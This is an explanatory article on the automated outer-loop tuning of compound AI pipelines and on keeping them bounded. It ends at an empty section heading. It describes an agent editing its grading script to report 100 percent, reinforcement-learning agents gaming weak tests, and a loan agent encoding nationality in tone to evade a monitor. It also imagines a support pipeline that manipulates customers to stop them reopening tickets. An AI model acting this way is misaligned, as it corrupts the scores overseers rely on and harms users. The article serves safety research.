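# Constraining the Automated Tuning of AI Pipelines So That They Stay Bounded

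## What it means to tune an AI pipeline from outside, and to keep it bounded

An AI pipeline, also called a composite or compound AI system, combines several models, prompts, tools and pieces of control code to perform one service, such as answering customers' questions or repairing faults in a company's software. The team that assembles a pipeline usually uses a developer's models without changing their weights. It changes the material around each model, which engineers call the harness: the prompts, the order of the steps, the available tools, the memory, and the rules for what the model sees at each point.

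The harness often matters as much as the model. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark between harnesses around the same model. Until recently, people did most of the tuning by hand, reading the failures, adjusting a prompt and trying again. Software took over parts of this work, beginning with the wording of prompts. Lee and colleagues think coding agents (language models that can run developer tools and edit code) became good enough to rewrite whole harnesses only around early 2026.

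Outer optimization is a search that changes the pipeline from outside, scores each version and keeps the better ones. *Turbo Harness* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an inner loop produces feedback on the current harness and an outer loop uses that feedback to diagnose faults and propose an improved version.

### The outer loop

A hypothetical software company answers its support tickets with a pipeline of four modules. A retriever finds help articles and earlier tickets, a drafter writes a reply, a checker compares the reply with company policy, and a router decides whether to send it, pass the ticket to a person or close the ticket. The company wants to solve its customers' problems, but solved problems are hard to count, so the team measures the share of tickets "closed within 24 hours", which is easy to count. It replays 200 past tickets with simulated customers. A ticket counts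 as a success if it is closed at the end of the 24 hours, and as a failure if the customer has reopened it by then.

That share is the proxy score, the number that the search maximizes. Solved problems are the true quality, which the score is meant to measure and may miss. The 200 tickets are the search set. One round of the search goes like this:

1. Run the incumbent, the version currently in place, on the search set and save the full record: prompts, model outputs, tool calls and the result for each task.
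2. Summarize the failures. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) sorts the saved records into clusters, each of them a failure pattern grounded in the grading program's verdicts.
3. Give the summary to the proposer, the model or program that writes new versions. It returns one or more candidates.
4. Score every candidate on the same search set.
5. Keep the highest scorer as the incumbent, log the rest, and start again.

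In the invented company, the incumbent might close 110 of the 200 tickets. The summary shows a cluster of refund requests that the router hands to a person, who is asleep for half of the 24 hours. One candidate lets the drafter settle small refunds by itself. It closes 124 tickets, so it becomes the new incumbent.

Real systems vary this procedure. Lee and colleagues omit the summary and have their proposer, a coding agent, search the raw logs of every earlier candidate. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds, and in the most demanding setting the proposer reads a median of 82 files per round. On a text-classification test, the median candidate scored 50.0 when the proposer could read the raw logs, 34.9 when it had only scores and summaries, and 34.6 when it had only scores. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a search that uses fewer resources. It makes one limited change at a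 time, tries it on a single task, and drops the candidate unless that task turns from failure to success.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, write the loop in a form that covers most of these variants. The models stay fixed, so a harness $H$ identifies a version of the pipeline. Running it on a task $x$ produces a trajectory $\tau_{H,x}$, the record of everything the pipeline did, and a reward function $r$ grades that trajectory. The score of $H$ on a search set $X$ is the average grade:

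$$S_X(H) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} r(x, \tau_{H,x})$$

In round $t$ the proposer $P$ reads the accumulated history $F_{t-1}$ and writes a set of candidates $C_t$. Whichever version scores highest becomes the incumbent:

$$C_t = \text{Propose}(P; F_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = \underset{H \,\in\, \{H_{t-1}\} \cup C_t}{\arg\max}\; S_X(H)$$

Because the search compares saved scores, the version left after the last round is the highest scorer of all the versions it ever tried.

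Two properties of the formula cause most of the problems. First, the score is an average over a finite set of tasks, often from very few runs, so a candidate can win by luck. The search in *WHALE* (2026), for example, runs each task once per candidate. Second, the support-ticket version of $r$ grades only how each ticket ends, not how the pipeline got there, what it stored along the way, or what else it did.

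### Bounded services, and pressure on the whole

Much early writing on AI risk pictured a single powerful system with open-ended goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described a growing collection of AI services that together could perform every task. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Translation is the standard example. A good translator may need wide knowledge of the world, but its task ends when the text is translated. Staying in operation or acquiring more computers would help a system with long-term aims, but would waste a translator's resources.

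Drexler concludes from this that stronger optimization can make a service safer, contrary to the usual worry. Abilities that the task does not need use resources without improving results, so a search that penalizes resource use removes them. An efficient translation system, for example, will never plan a route for a vehicle. Drexler's argument requires that the objective have limits in space, time and scope, and that the value function penalize resource use and unintended effects on people. A bounded pipeline, then, is one that keeps to a specified task with limited resources, time and side effects.

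The support-ticket score fails these conditions. It includes no penalties, and its 24-hour limit on each ticket is weaker than it looks because the search adds up results over all 200 tickets. If something carries over between tickets, the pipeline earns credit for anything it does on one ticket that helps with a later one. Whether anything carries over is a design choice. Lee and colleagues search over harnesses whose state resets between tasks, and they contrast this with work on memories that persist across a stream of tasks.

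Selecting whole pipelines by outcome can undo what dividing the system into bounded services achieved. When people join such services by hand, the combination has no aim beyond what a user asks of it, and Drexler points out that the parts can even compete with and criticize one another. The outer loop selects any arrangement that raises the final score, without checking whether the retriever retrieves well. The gain may come from the connections between modules, such as what the router stores, what the drafter reads back, or which signal gets a draft past the checker. After enough rounds, the modules may jointly steer toward closing tickets, although no single module has that job. The system as a whole would then act as the optimizer that Drexler left out of every part.

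Drexler's report allows for something close to this. It warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, that evolutionary pressures can produce agents from lesser systems, and that no clear line separates agents from non-agents. Drexler expected such behaviour to be easier to avoid in systems of stable, task-focused parts than in a self-modifying agent. Richard Ngo (2019) was less confident in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Ngo argued that combining modules to do well on new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, and that a service trained to combine them would probably need very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans. If that service became goal-oriented, the bounded modules would be its tools. Ngo guessed Drexler would reply that the combining service could itself consist of bounded services, and thought their real disagreement was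 over how competitive such a system would be.

Unlike Ngo's overseer, an outer loop works during development, and the company can switch it off before release. This difference favours Drexler. The released pipeline keeps whatever the search selected, which may be a set of fixed behaviours or may include components that work toward the outcome while the pipeline runs. Drexler calls the middle ground a tropism, a system-level tendency that local incentives produce without any plan, much as a plant bends toward light. He warns against mistaking a tropism for a will, but the concern about pipelines requires only that some parts keep the system working toward an outcome across tasks.

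### Three failures

A rise in the score can mislead in several ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Overfitting means gains on the search set that do not appear on fresh tasks of the same kind. Suppose 30 of the company's 200 tickets date from a week when its billing system was down. A candidate whose router answers every message containing "invoice" with the outage notice closes all 30, but the gain disappears the next month, when there is no outage. The more candidates the search compares on the same 200 tickets, the more likely it is to pick one that scores well by accident, though theory bounds the expected overfitting when the number of choices is finite.

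Ding and colleagues measured how common this is by running three tuning systems on four benchmarks with 11 models, in 25 combinations. In 21 of these, tuning gave a statistically significant gain on the search set. On average, 54 percent of that gain vanished when they disabled the shortcuts that an audit had found, and another 14 percent came from extra computation, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote. In five of the 21, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, which the search had not used. The audit had attributed none of the gain to overfitting in two of those five, so audits evidently miss some of it. Ding and colleagues use "overfitting" for any gain that rests on a quirk of the benchmark, including quirks that its held-out tasks share, so part of the 54 percent belongs under the next heading.

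Metric exploitation means raising the proxy score, even on fresh tasks, without improving true quality. In the company's pipeline, a candidate could close each ticket as soon as its first reply goes out and tell customers to open a new one if the trouble persists. This would score as well next month as it did on the 200 tickets, but customers' problems would not be solved any faster. Drexler describes a subtler form in systems that give advice. Optimizing an adviser for results rewards it for distorting costs and risks so that the client accepts its advice. A support pipeline could likewise raise its score by persuading customers that their problem is over.

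The crudest form is tampering with the grader. *Harmony Harness* (2026) includes a deliberate test in which a harness could write to the files that scored it, without the usual protections. The agent tampered with the grading script, and the run then reported 100 percent on every measure. Milder cases are harder to tell from progress. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) notes that measured reward generally rises with optimization pressure while true performance eventually falls. It also describes real gains on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, from rules that stop an agent from repeating dead-end actions and make it verify preconditions. Those gains held up on held-out types of task. On the same benchmark, one search by Ding and colleagues reached a perfect score with 503 lines of fixed rules that never called the language model.

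A little arithmetic sorts the two failures. Write $\Delta S_{\text{search}}$ for the gain on the search set, $\Delta S_{\text{fresh}}$ for the expected gain in the same score on fresh tasks, and $\Delta Q$ for the gain in true quality on the same scale. Then

$$\Delta S_{\text{search}} = \Delta Q + (\Delta S_{\text{fresh}} - \Delta Q) + (\Delta S_{\text{search}} - \Delta S_{\text{fresh}})$$

The middle bracket is metric exploitation and the last is overfitting. Suppose the company's score rises by 15 points on the 200 tickets and by 9 on new ones, while the share of customers whose problem was solved rises by 4 points. Then 4 of the 15 points are real improvement, 5 are metric exploitation and 6 are overfitting. The equation holds for any three numbers, so it proves nothing by itself.

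It leaves out the selection of goal-pursuing structure, meaning parts of a pipeline that keep it working toward an outcome across tasks, for example by planning, tracking state or gaining resources beyond the request. Suppose the proposer adds a memory so that the drafter can look up which version of the product a customer has. Later rounds extend the memory to record which customers reopened their tickets, at what hour and after what kind of reply, and the other modules start to use it. The drafter offers a small credit to customers who often reopen tickets. The router sends them the closing note late at night, when they seldom answer. Every module still does its narrow job, but the pipeline now manages its customers across tickets to keep them from reopening.

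No term in the equation identifies this, because it concerns how the pipeline gets its score. Some of that memory is good service, and true quality may rise with the proxy, at least for a while. But the pipeline is no longer bounded, because it keeps information beyond the current ticket and acts on people to improve later results. It is disputed whether the searches now in use produce anything like this. Tuning can certainly add general rules aimed at the scorer. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness acquired a standing instruction to identify what the verifier rewards, though a sensible engineer might write the same rule.

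### Why one remedy does not cover the rest

Fresh tickets expose the invoice rule but not the instant closing, which scores just as well on them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, show the same gap in real benchmarks. In one set of questions about U.S. Treasury documents, 95.2 percent of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table, so a harness can learn to look there. No number of held-out questions would expose this habit, because they draw on the same documents, but it would fail on documents with another layout. To test for such shortcuts, they kept 21 held-out programming tasks the same and changed only the formatting of the issues and the order of the fields in tool outputs. The gain of a harness tuned by a rival method fell from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points. That loss equals a single task, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. The difference is clearer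 on their synthetic benchmark, where, with the known shortcuts removed, their own method reached 38.30 percent accuracy and the rival 18.27 percent.

Changing the presentation would not reveal the customer memory either, because the memory depends on customers returning, not on layout. Tests on held-out tickets could miss it entirely if each ticket came from a new customer, because the memory would start empty.

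Suppose the company instead fixes the metric, so that a ticket counts as solved only if the customer confirms it and does not return within 30 days. Closing tickets instantly no longer raises the score, but the search can overfit the 200 tickets just as easily, because the sample is no larger. The longer window also makes it more useful to know which customers tend to come back and what keeps them quiet, so a better measure of what the company wants can make the search more likely to produce goal-pursuing structure.

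Clearing the memory after every ticket blocks that route. The invoice rule and the instant closing remain, because neither needs memory. The reset also removes part of the real gain, because the drafter can no longer look up the customer's product version.

Proposed limits on an outer search are meant to keep most of its gains while preventing it from selecting goal-pursuing structure. One proposal restricts the degrees of freedom, the independent choices that the search may set. Another tunes each module to its own specification and never to the final outcome. Others leave the search open but test every change before adopting it, or add penalties for cost, complexity and scope to the score. Some change how candidates are selected, by using several independent graders, sampling from the good candidates instead of taking the best, stopping the search early, or letting people choose.

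## Restricting what the search may change

The most direct proposal limits what the proposer may write. Call the set of all versions it could produce the design space, $\mathcal{H}$. Every incumbent comes from this set, so if no version in $\mathcal{H}$ can hold a memory of customers, the search cannot select one that does, however badly the score tracks solved problems and however many rounds the search runs. The limit works without having to detect a bad candidate, as a test must, or outweigh what the candidate gains, as a penalty must. It also still holds as proposers improve, because a better proposer may learn to get candidates past a test but still cannot write something that the system gives it no means to express.

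A small search space is also easy to inspect. A team with 100 possible configurations can look at every one before the search starts. If the proposer writes free code, the team can read only the winner and perhaps a few others. Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in a model's weights, because a reader can spot brittle chains of special cases. That is plausible for their candidates, which are single Python files. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), production harnesses run to tens of thousands of lines, which makes them much harder to read closely.

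### The search spaces, from narrow to wide

*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, models a pipeline as a graph. Each node performs an operation, such as a model call or a document search, and has numerical parameters (such as a model's temperature, which sets how random its output is) and textual ones (such as its prompt). Edges carry the output of one node to another. Some methods tune only the parameters, while others also change the graph. The search spaces now in use can be ordered more finely than this two-way split.

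The narrowest search space contains only numerical settings. The support-ticket company could let the search choose among five temperatures for the drafter, four numbers of articles for the retriever and five confidence thresholds for the checker, which makes 100 configurations. None of them can build a memory, but the search can still exploit the metric if the team includes a poorly chosen setting. For example, if the team adds the hour at which the closing note goes out, the search may pick 3 a.m. for everyone.

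The next option is to let the search change prompts and examples but not the order of the steps, as DSPy, MIPRO and GEPA do. DSPy, a Python library for building pipelines out of modules, runs the pipeline on training tasks and puts the runs that scored well into the prompts as worked examples. MIPRO and its successor, MIPROv2, search over instructions and examples together, using a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth trying. GEPA has a language model read the records of earlier runs and rewrite the prompts.

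AFlow searches over that order, including which modules run, in what sequence, and what each receives. Less restricted systems write arbitrary agent code. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a "meta agent" programs new agents and draws on its earlier discoveries. Meta-Harness lets the proposer rewrite prompts, retrieval, memory and control flow. The distinction between searching over workflows and writing code is loose in practice, since AFlow also represents its workflows as Python code.

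The widest search space includes the improvement procedure itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the task agent and the agent that proposes changes into one editable program, so a candidate can alter how later candidates are generated. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related systems. Gödel Agent aims to search the whole space of agent designs, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a software task. A company cannot switch off the search before releasing a system like Live-SWE-agent, because the search is part of the product.

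| What the search may alter | Examples | Could it build the customer memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | Temperature, thresholds | No |
| Prompts and examples | DSPy, MIPROv2, GEPA | Only if the pipeline can already write something that it reads on later tickets |
| Wiring between fixed modules | AFlow | Only if some module already stores information, which the search could then route to the others |
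| Arbitrary agent code | ADAS, Meta-Harness | Yes, unless the surrounding system clears all state between tickets |
| The improvement procedure | Hyperagents, Gödel Agent | Yes, and it could make later candidates likelier to contain one |

The condition for prompts is easier to meet than it looks. The company's retriever searches earlier tickets, so if the pipeline's replies enter that archive, the pipeline already has a memory. Without any new tools or code, a new prompt could tell the drafter to end its replies to customers who reopen tickets with a particular phrase, and to offer a credit whenever that phrase appears in a customer's old tickets. The search would reward this prompt only if the replayed replies entered the archive and some customers appeared more than once among the 200 tickets, but a team could easily set up its replay that way without thinking about it.

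Searches over code do find uses for memory. Shah and Kathrotia list it among the mechanisms that optimizers repeatedly invent, with examples ranging from code that restores the working directory between commands to separate stores for current work and past experience. In *Hyperagents*, the search added persistent memory and performance tracking to its own improvement procedure. These stores served ordinary engineering purposes, which are very different from managing customers, but they make it unsafe to assume that a search with access to code will leave memory unchanged.

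### Ways to cap the degrees of freedom

With fixed wiring, people decide which inputs each module receives. If the router's notes never reach the drafter, rewriting prompts cannot make the drafter use them.

A list of allowed tools does the same for actions. For systems that edit their own code, Shah and Kathrotia add that a modified harness must never hold wider access to files, networks or processes than the version it came from. Write $A(H)$ for the access that a version has. The rule requires $A(H_{t}) \subseteq A(H_{t-1})$ in every round, so

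$$A(H_t) \subseteq A(H_{t-1}) \subseteq \dots \subseteq A(H_0)$$

and after any number of rounds the pipeline still has no more access than people gave the first version. The check must run outside the code that the search can edit, or a candidate could remove it.

A limit on prompt length greatly reduces the number of possible prompts, because each extra token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies that number by the size of the vocabulary. It also prevents a common problem in which an optimizer adds a rule after every failure and the instructions keep growing. Some searches instead limit how much the prompt can change in each round.

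Banning persistent state means clearing everything between tasks. The pipeline's action on ticket $k$ is then a function of that ticket and chance alone:

$$a_k = f_H(x_k, \omega_k)$$

where $x_k$ is what the pipeline can see when it handles the ticket and $\omega_k$ is randomness. Nothing that happened on ticket $k-1$ can affect $a_k$ except through $x_k$. The reset therefore has to cover every place that the pipeline can write to and later read from: customer notes, cached files and, in this company, the archive of old tickets.

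The company can still give the drafter each customer's product version. Its account system, which the search cannot edit, can fill in a single field that the pipeline can read but not change. If there are 12 product versions, this field carries at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits about each customer, and none of that information is about how often the customer complains.

The search should also be unable to change the evaluator. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts, tests and logs kept in read-only storage outside the sandbox, the closed environment in which a candidate runs, since a search can otherwise raise its score by editing the grader. Even in *Hyperagents*, the main experiments fixed both the evaluation protocol and the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system would be able to change both, and they report a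 preliminary test in which the agent could edit the selection rule. In Meta-Harness, a written guide tells the proposer which files it may modify. Unlike read-only storage, the guide works only if the proposer follows it.

### How much a small space protects against luck

A standard argument from learning theory shows how the size of the space limits overfitting. Suppose the company draws its $n$ tickets independently from the same distribution as future tickets, and each scores between 0 and 1. Let $S(H)$ be the expected score of version $H$ on a fresh ticket, and $S_X(H)$ its average on the search set. For one version fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives

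$$\Pr\big(|S_X(H) - S(H)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The search picks its winner after seeing the scores, so the guarantee has to hold for every version at once. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances:

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } H \in \mathcal{H} \text{ is off by more than } \varepsilon\big) \le 2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

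Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-choice bound:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every version's score on the search set is within $\varepsilon$ of its true average, including the winner's, whatever method the search used.

With $\delta = 0.05$ and the 100 numerical configurations, $\ln 4000 \approx 8.3$, so 200 tickets give $\varepsilon \approx 0.144$, or about 14 points, and 2,000 tickets give 4.6 points. The refund candidate in the invented company raised the score from 110 to 124 tickets out of 200. That gain of 7 points is smaller than the 14-point bound, so it could be luck. Adding configurations increases $\varepsilon$ slowly because $|\mathcal{H}|$ enters through a logarithm. With 10,000 configurations and 200 tickets, $\varepsilon$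 is about 18 points.

The bound is much looser if the search may write free text. A prompt of 50 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000 can take $50{,}000^{50}$ forms, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 541. With 200 tickets, the bound is 117 points on a 100-point scale, so it guarantees nothing. The company would need about 109,000 tickets to reduce it to 5 points.

A team can count only the versions that the search tried, perhaps 60 of them, if it wrote them all before scoring any. If a proposer reads the records of the 200 tickets before writing its next candidate, it can fit the candidate to those tickets, so the count must include every candidate it might have written. The same applies if the team widens the search space after a disappointing run on the same tickets.

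The bound describes the worst case, and a useless bound does not imply that the search will overfit badly. Lee and colleagues think code has some natural protection, because coding models tend to propose coherent algorithms over hard-coded answers. A variant of the bound can take account of this. Before seeing any tickets, assign each version a probability $p(H)$, for instance the probability that a language model gives to its text, and divide $\delta$ among the versions in proportion. The error allowed for version $H$ becomes

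$$\varepsilon(H) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p(H)) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the model assigns each token of a fluent 50-token prompt a probability of about one in seven, the bound is 50 points on 200 tickets and 16 points on 2,000. These bounds are still weak, but they are no longer vacuous.

None of this touches metric exploitation, because the bound only compares the score on old tickets with the same score on new ones.

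### What narrowing costs

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, split the shortfall of a tuned harness into parts that narrowing affects differently. They study personal assistants that learn one user's preferences while the model stays fixed. Let $R$ be the expected loss on the user's tasks, $f^*$ the ideal behaviour, $c^*$ the best harness in the design space, $\hat{c}$ the one that looks best on the available evidence, and $\tilde{c}$ the one that the search actually delivers. Then

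$$R(\tilde{c}) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(c^*) - R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{c}) - R(c^*)}_{\text{generalization}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde{c}) - R(\hat{c})}_{\text{optimization}}$$

Approximation error arises when the search space lacks the ideal design. Generalization error comes from choosing a design on limited evidence, and optimization error comes from failing to find the design that the evidence best supports. Narrowing the space can raise approximation error but never lower it, and it usually lowers generalization error.

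Their memory experiment shows the trade-off. In a simulated set of phone, payment and music applications, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to respect eight preferences, such as signing text messages with the user's first name. Gan and colleagues varied the number of learned statements in its memory from none to 150. With no memory, the assistant violated applicable preferences about 77 percent of the time. The violation rate fell to 20 percent with ten statements but rose to between 25 and 27 percent with 20 to 150, even though every statement concerned a preference the assistant had to respect.

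To explain this, they suppose that $n$ pieces of feedback must support $L$ statements, so each statement gets $\lfloor n/L \rfloor$ pieces and a majority vote settles it. If each piece is right with probability $1/2 + \gamma$, a vote goes wrong with probability at most $e^{-2\gamma^2 \lfloor n/L \rfloor}$. Adding up the $L$ votes bounds the expected generalization error, and a second term covers the share of the user's $d$ preferences for which the memory has no room:

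$$\frac{\max(d-L,\,0)}{d} + L\,e^{-2\gamma^2 \lfloor n/L \rfloor}$$

With 8 preferences, 200 pieces of feedback and $\gamma = 0.3$, the total is 0.38 for 5 statements, 0.09 for 8, 0.27 for 10, and above 1 for 20. The best size is 8 statements, just enough to cover the preferences.

However, the experiment does not test this mechanism. Gan and colleagues collected their statements beforehand and lengthened the memory with paraphrases and repeats, so a longer memory did not leave less evidence for each statement. The model may instead follow long lists less reliably. The rise is also small compared with the initial fall, and it comes from one model on 12 tasks. The result supports a cap on memory size, but it doesn't establish where to set the cap for another pipeline.

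Another of their experiments shows why a wider space may not help. They ran four self-updating methods for 24 interactions on five preferences. Two of the methods ended with violation rates near 48 percent, compared with 7 percent for a memory that stated the preferences. These methods could already have used that memory, so a wider space would not have closed the gap. Part of the gap was unavoidable, because the feedback did not include the exact wording that two of the five preferences required.

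### Short prompts and capable models

With a capable model, a small change to the pipeline can greatly change what it does, so limiting the size of changes does not reliably limit their effects. The instruction "Do whatever keeps this customer from reopening the ticket" has nine words, but a strong model can supply the planning, timing and persuasion. The search has added very little information, so the finite-choice bound is no worse, but the pipeline may no longer be bounded in the other sense of keeping to its task.

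The theory in *Harness Evolution as Learning* makes this more precise. It assumes that text in the context only shifts weight among behaviours the model learned in training, so a search over text alone can reach only mixtures of those behaviours, and not necessarily every mixture. This is a real restriction for a weak model, but it excludes little for a model that can already plan, persuade and keep records. A company that swaps in a stronger model therefore widens its design space even if the harness stays the same. Text can still have a large effect on a small model. In the paper's tests, one sentence stating the sign-off preference cut violations from 100 percent to zero.

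One response is to let the search choose only among prompts that people have written and read. Another is to restrict what any text could bring about, because the text itself is hard to limit. If no information passes between tickets, the nine-word instruction cannot make the drafter track a customer from one ticket to the next. If the drafter has no tool for credits, it cannot offer one. Even with these limits on memory and tools, the instruction could still lead the drafter to mislead a customer within a single ticket.

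### Designs that a narrow space leaves out

There is also evidence that narrow search spaces exclude good designs. Some of the preferences that Gan and colleagues tested needed arithmetic or a record of past payments. When the harness could only add text, even a perfect description left violation rates of 50 percent for a message checksum, 78 percent for using the customary bank card and 44 percent for a running total. When the harness could compute values or rewrite an action, the rates fell to 17 percent, zero and zero. Gan and colleagues sorted the preferences by testing whether a clear description was enough to enforce them, and they barred the model from running code, so the experiment shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. On software repairs, Shah and Kathrotia's search over text rules solved 1 of 40 held-out tasks, while two searches that could edit code solved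 16 and 17.

*Hyperagents* seems to support the widest search space, in which even the improvement procedure can change. Its agents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. Median test scores on the two tasks were 0.710 and 0.372 when the improvement procedure could change, and 0.0 and 0.213 when it was frozen in its initial form, essentially one line telling the agent to modify any part of the code.

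But the frozen procedure was a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-modifying coding agent that gets its improvement instructions from a fixed, hand-written step, which they adapted to each domain themselves. It scored 0.590 and 0.348, and over five runs the difference from the fully open system was not statistically significant. On coding, the task the fixed step was designed for, the older system scored 0.307 on the full benchmark and the open one 0.267. Much of the gain from the widest search space came from replacing work that people could do by hand, and a company that keeps its search narrow has to do that work itself.

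## Tuning each module to its own specification

A team can limit what the score rewards instead of what the search can write. The team scores each module only on whether that module did its own job, and never uses the ticket's outcome to tune any module. A phrase that makes customers give up does not raise the drafter's score, and neither does a note that tells the router when to send the closing message. The proposer may still write either one by accident, but the search does not favour it.

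Tuning each module to its own specification applies Drexler's division into bounded services to the tuning itself, since tuning the modules to a single end-to-end score can undo that division. It also responds to a broader worry, described in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that enough training on the results of long tasks that affect the world will produce misaligned agents.

### Specifications for the four modules

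A local specification for module $k$ has three parts: the inputs that the module must handle, the form its output must take, and checks $c_k(x, y)$ that grade an output $y$ between 0 and 1, given only the input $x$. The team records $n$ inputs from earlier runs, and a version $m$ of the module scores

$$L_k(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_k\big(x_{k,i},\, m(x_{k,i})\big)$$

The end-to-end score $S_X(H)$ grades the whole run, so a module can raise it by changing what another module does. In $L_k$ the inputs are fixed recordings, and the formula has no term for anything that happens after the module returns its output. The support-ticket company might write these specifications:

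| Module | Input | Output | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The ticket's text | At most five articles or old tickets | Share of the documents marked relevant by support staff that it finds |
| Drafter | The ticket and five recorded documents | One reply | Every claim appears in the documents; the reply answers each question; a staff member expects it to solve the problem |
| Checker | A draft and the company's policy | Pass, or the rule that the draft breaks | Agreement with staff verdicts, with separate error rates for good and bad drafts |
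| Router | The ticket, the draft and the checker's verdict | Send, pass to a person, or close | Agreement with staff decisions; no closing before the customer confirms the fix |

Several of the exploits described earlier now gain nothing. Closing every ticket after the first reply breaks the router's rule. The credits for frequent complainers and the late-night closing notes earn no points, because no check measures reopening. The drafter also doesn't benefit from wording that the checker overlooks, provided that staff, not the checker, judge the drafts.

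Tuning can still exploit weaknesses in a module's own check. If only 5 percent of drafts break policy, a checker that passes everything agrees with the staff 95 percent of the time, so its specification needs separate error rates for drafts that break policy and drafts that follow it. Without the limit of five documents, the retriever could score perfectly by returning the whole archive. If a language model replaces the staff member who judges replies, tuning may produce replies in a confident tone that the model overrates. The drafter can also still learn the invoice rule, because the outage notice was the right reply during the week of the outage. But a reviewer can find faults like these by comparing one input with one output, whereas the customer memory was spread over several modules and many tickets.

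Local tuning also compares fewer options. Suppose each of the four modules has 100 possible configurations. An end-to-end search chooses among $100^4$, or 100 million, combinations, and the finite-choice bound for 200 tickets is about 24 points. Four separate searches cover 400 configurations, which gives a bound of 16 points with 200 recorded inputs per module. The smaller bound limits the error in the module scores, but not the error in the number of problems the assembled pipeline solves.

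### Crediting foresight without using the outcome

Local checks can penalize steps that help later. If a drafter asks the customer a clarifying question, it gets a low score on the answer check because it hasn't answered anything yet, even if asking is the quickest way to fix the problem. An end-to-end score would reflect the question's effect on the final outcome.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to give this credit without using the outcome. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The team, at Google DeepMind, designed it for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training favours the action $a$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards, with a discount $\gamma$ for delay:

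$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training goes like this:

1. The agent works through a whole task, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
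2. The training code cuts the record into single steps.
3. The overseer, which can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, grades each step without seeing what it led to.
4. The code adds this approval to the immediate reward and updates the agent on the total for that step alone.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the effect with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts in training that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all later states, so paths run through them to every later reward. MONA counts only the rewards of the current step, so no such path passes through a later state. A path to the overseer's approval remains, so an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

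In a pipeline, a step corresponds to one module's output. A support lead can read the drafter's clarifying question and approve it as useful, whether or not the customer ever answers.

The experiments used three environments, each with a cheat that takes at least two steps. In the two with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both training methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether they used later rewards to train earlier steps.

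In the coding environment, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With ten random seeds per method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests.

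The other language task was a two-step loan decision. The model summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The data were built so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With $+1$ for a right decision and $-1$ for a wrong one, the best score without nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent exceeded this while barely triggering the monitor, because it summarized the same facts in a warmer or more doubtful tone depending on nationality. The MONA agent stayed near 0.4, and swapping the nationality in the applications did not affect its score.

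The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the released results, that ordinary training ended with the cheat in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent, while MONA with a perfect overseer ended with 0.0 and 99.9 percent. These figures describe the original runs and are not a replication of the training.

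All three cheats were known in advance, and the researchers had told the coding model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. The results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards stops cheats that need two steps. It does not stop cheats that fit into one step, so in the coding environment the agent could still write code that recognizes each expected test and returns the stored answer.

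### What the approval costs

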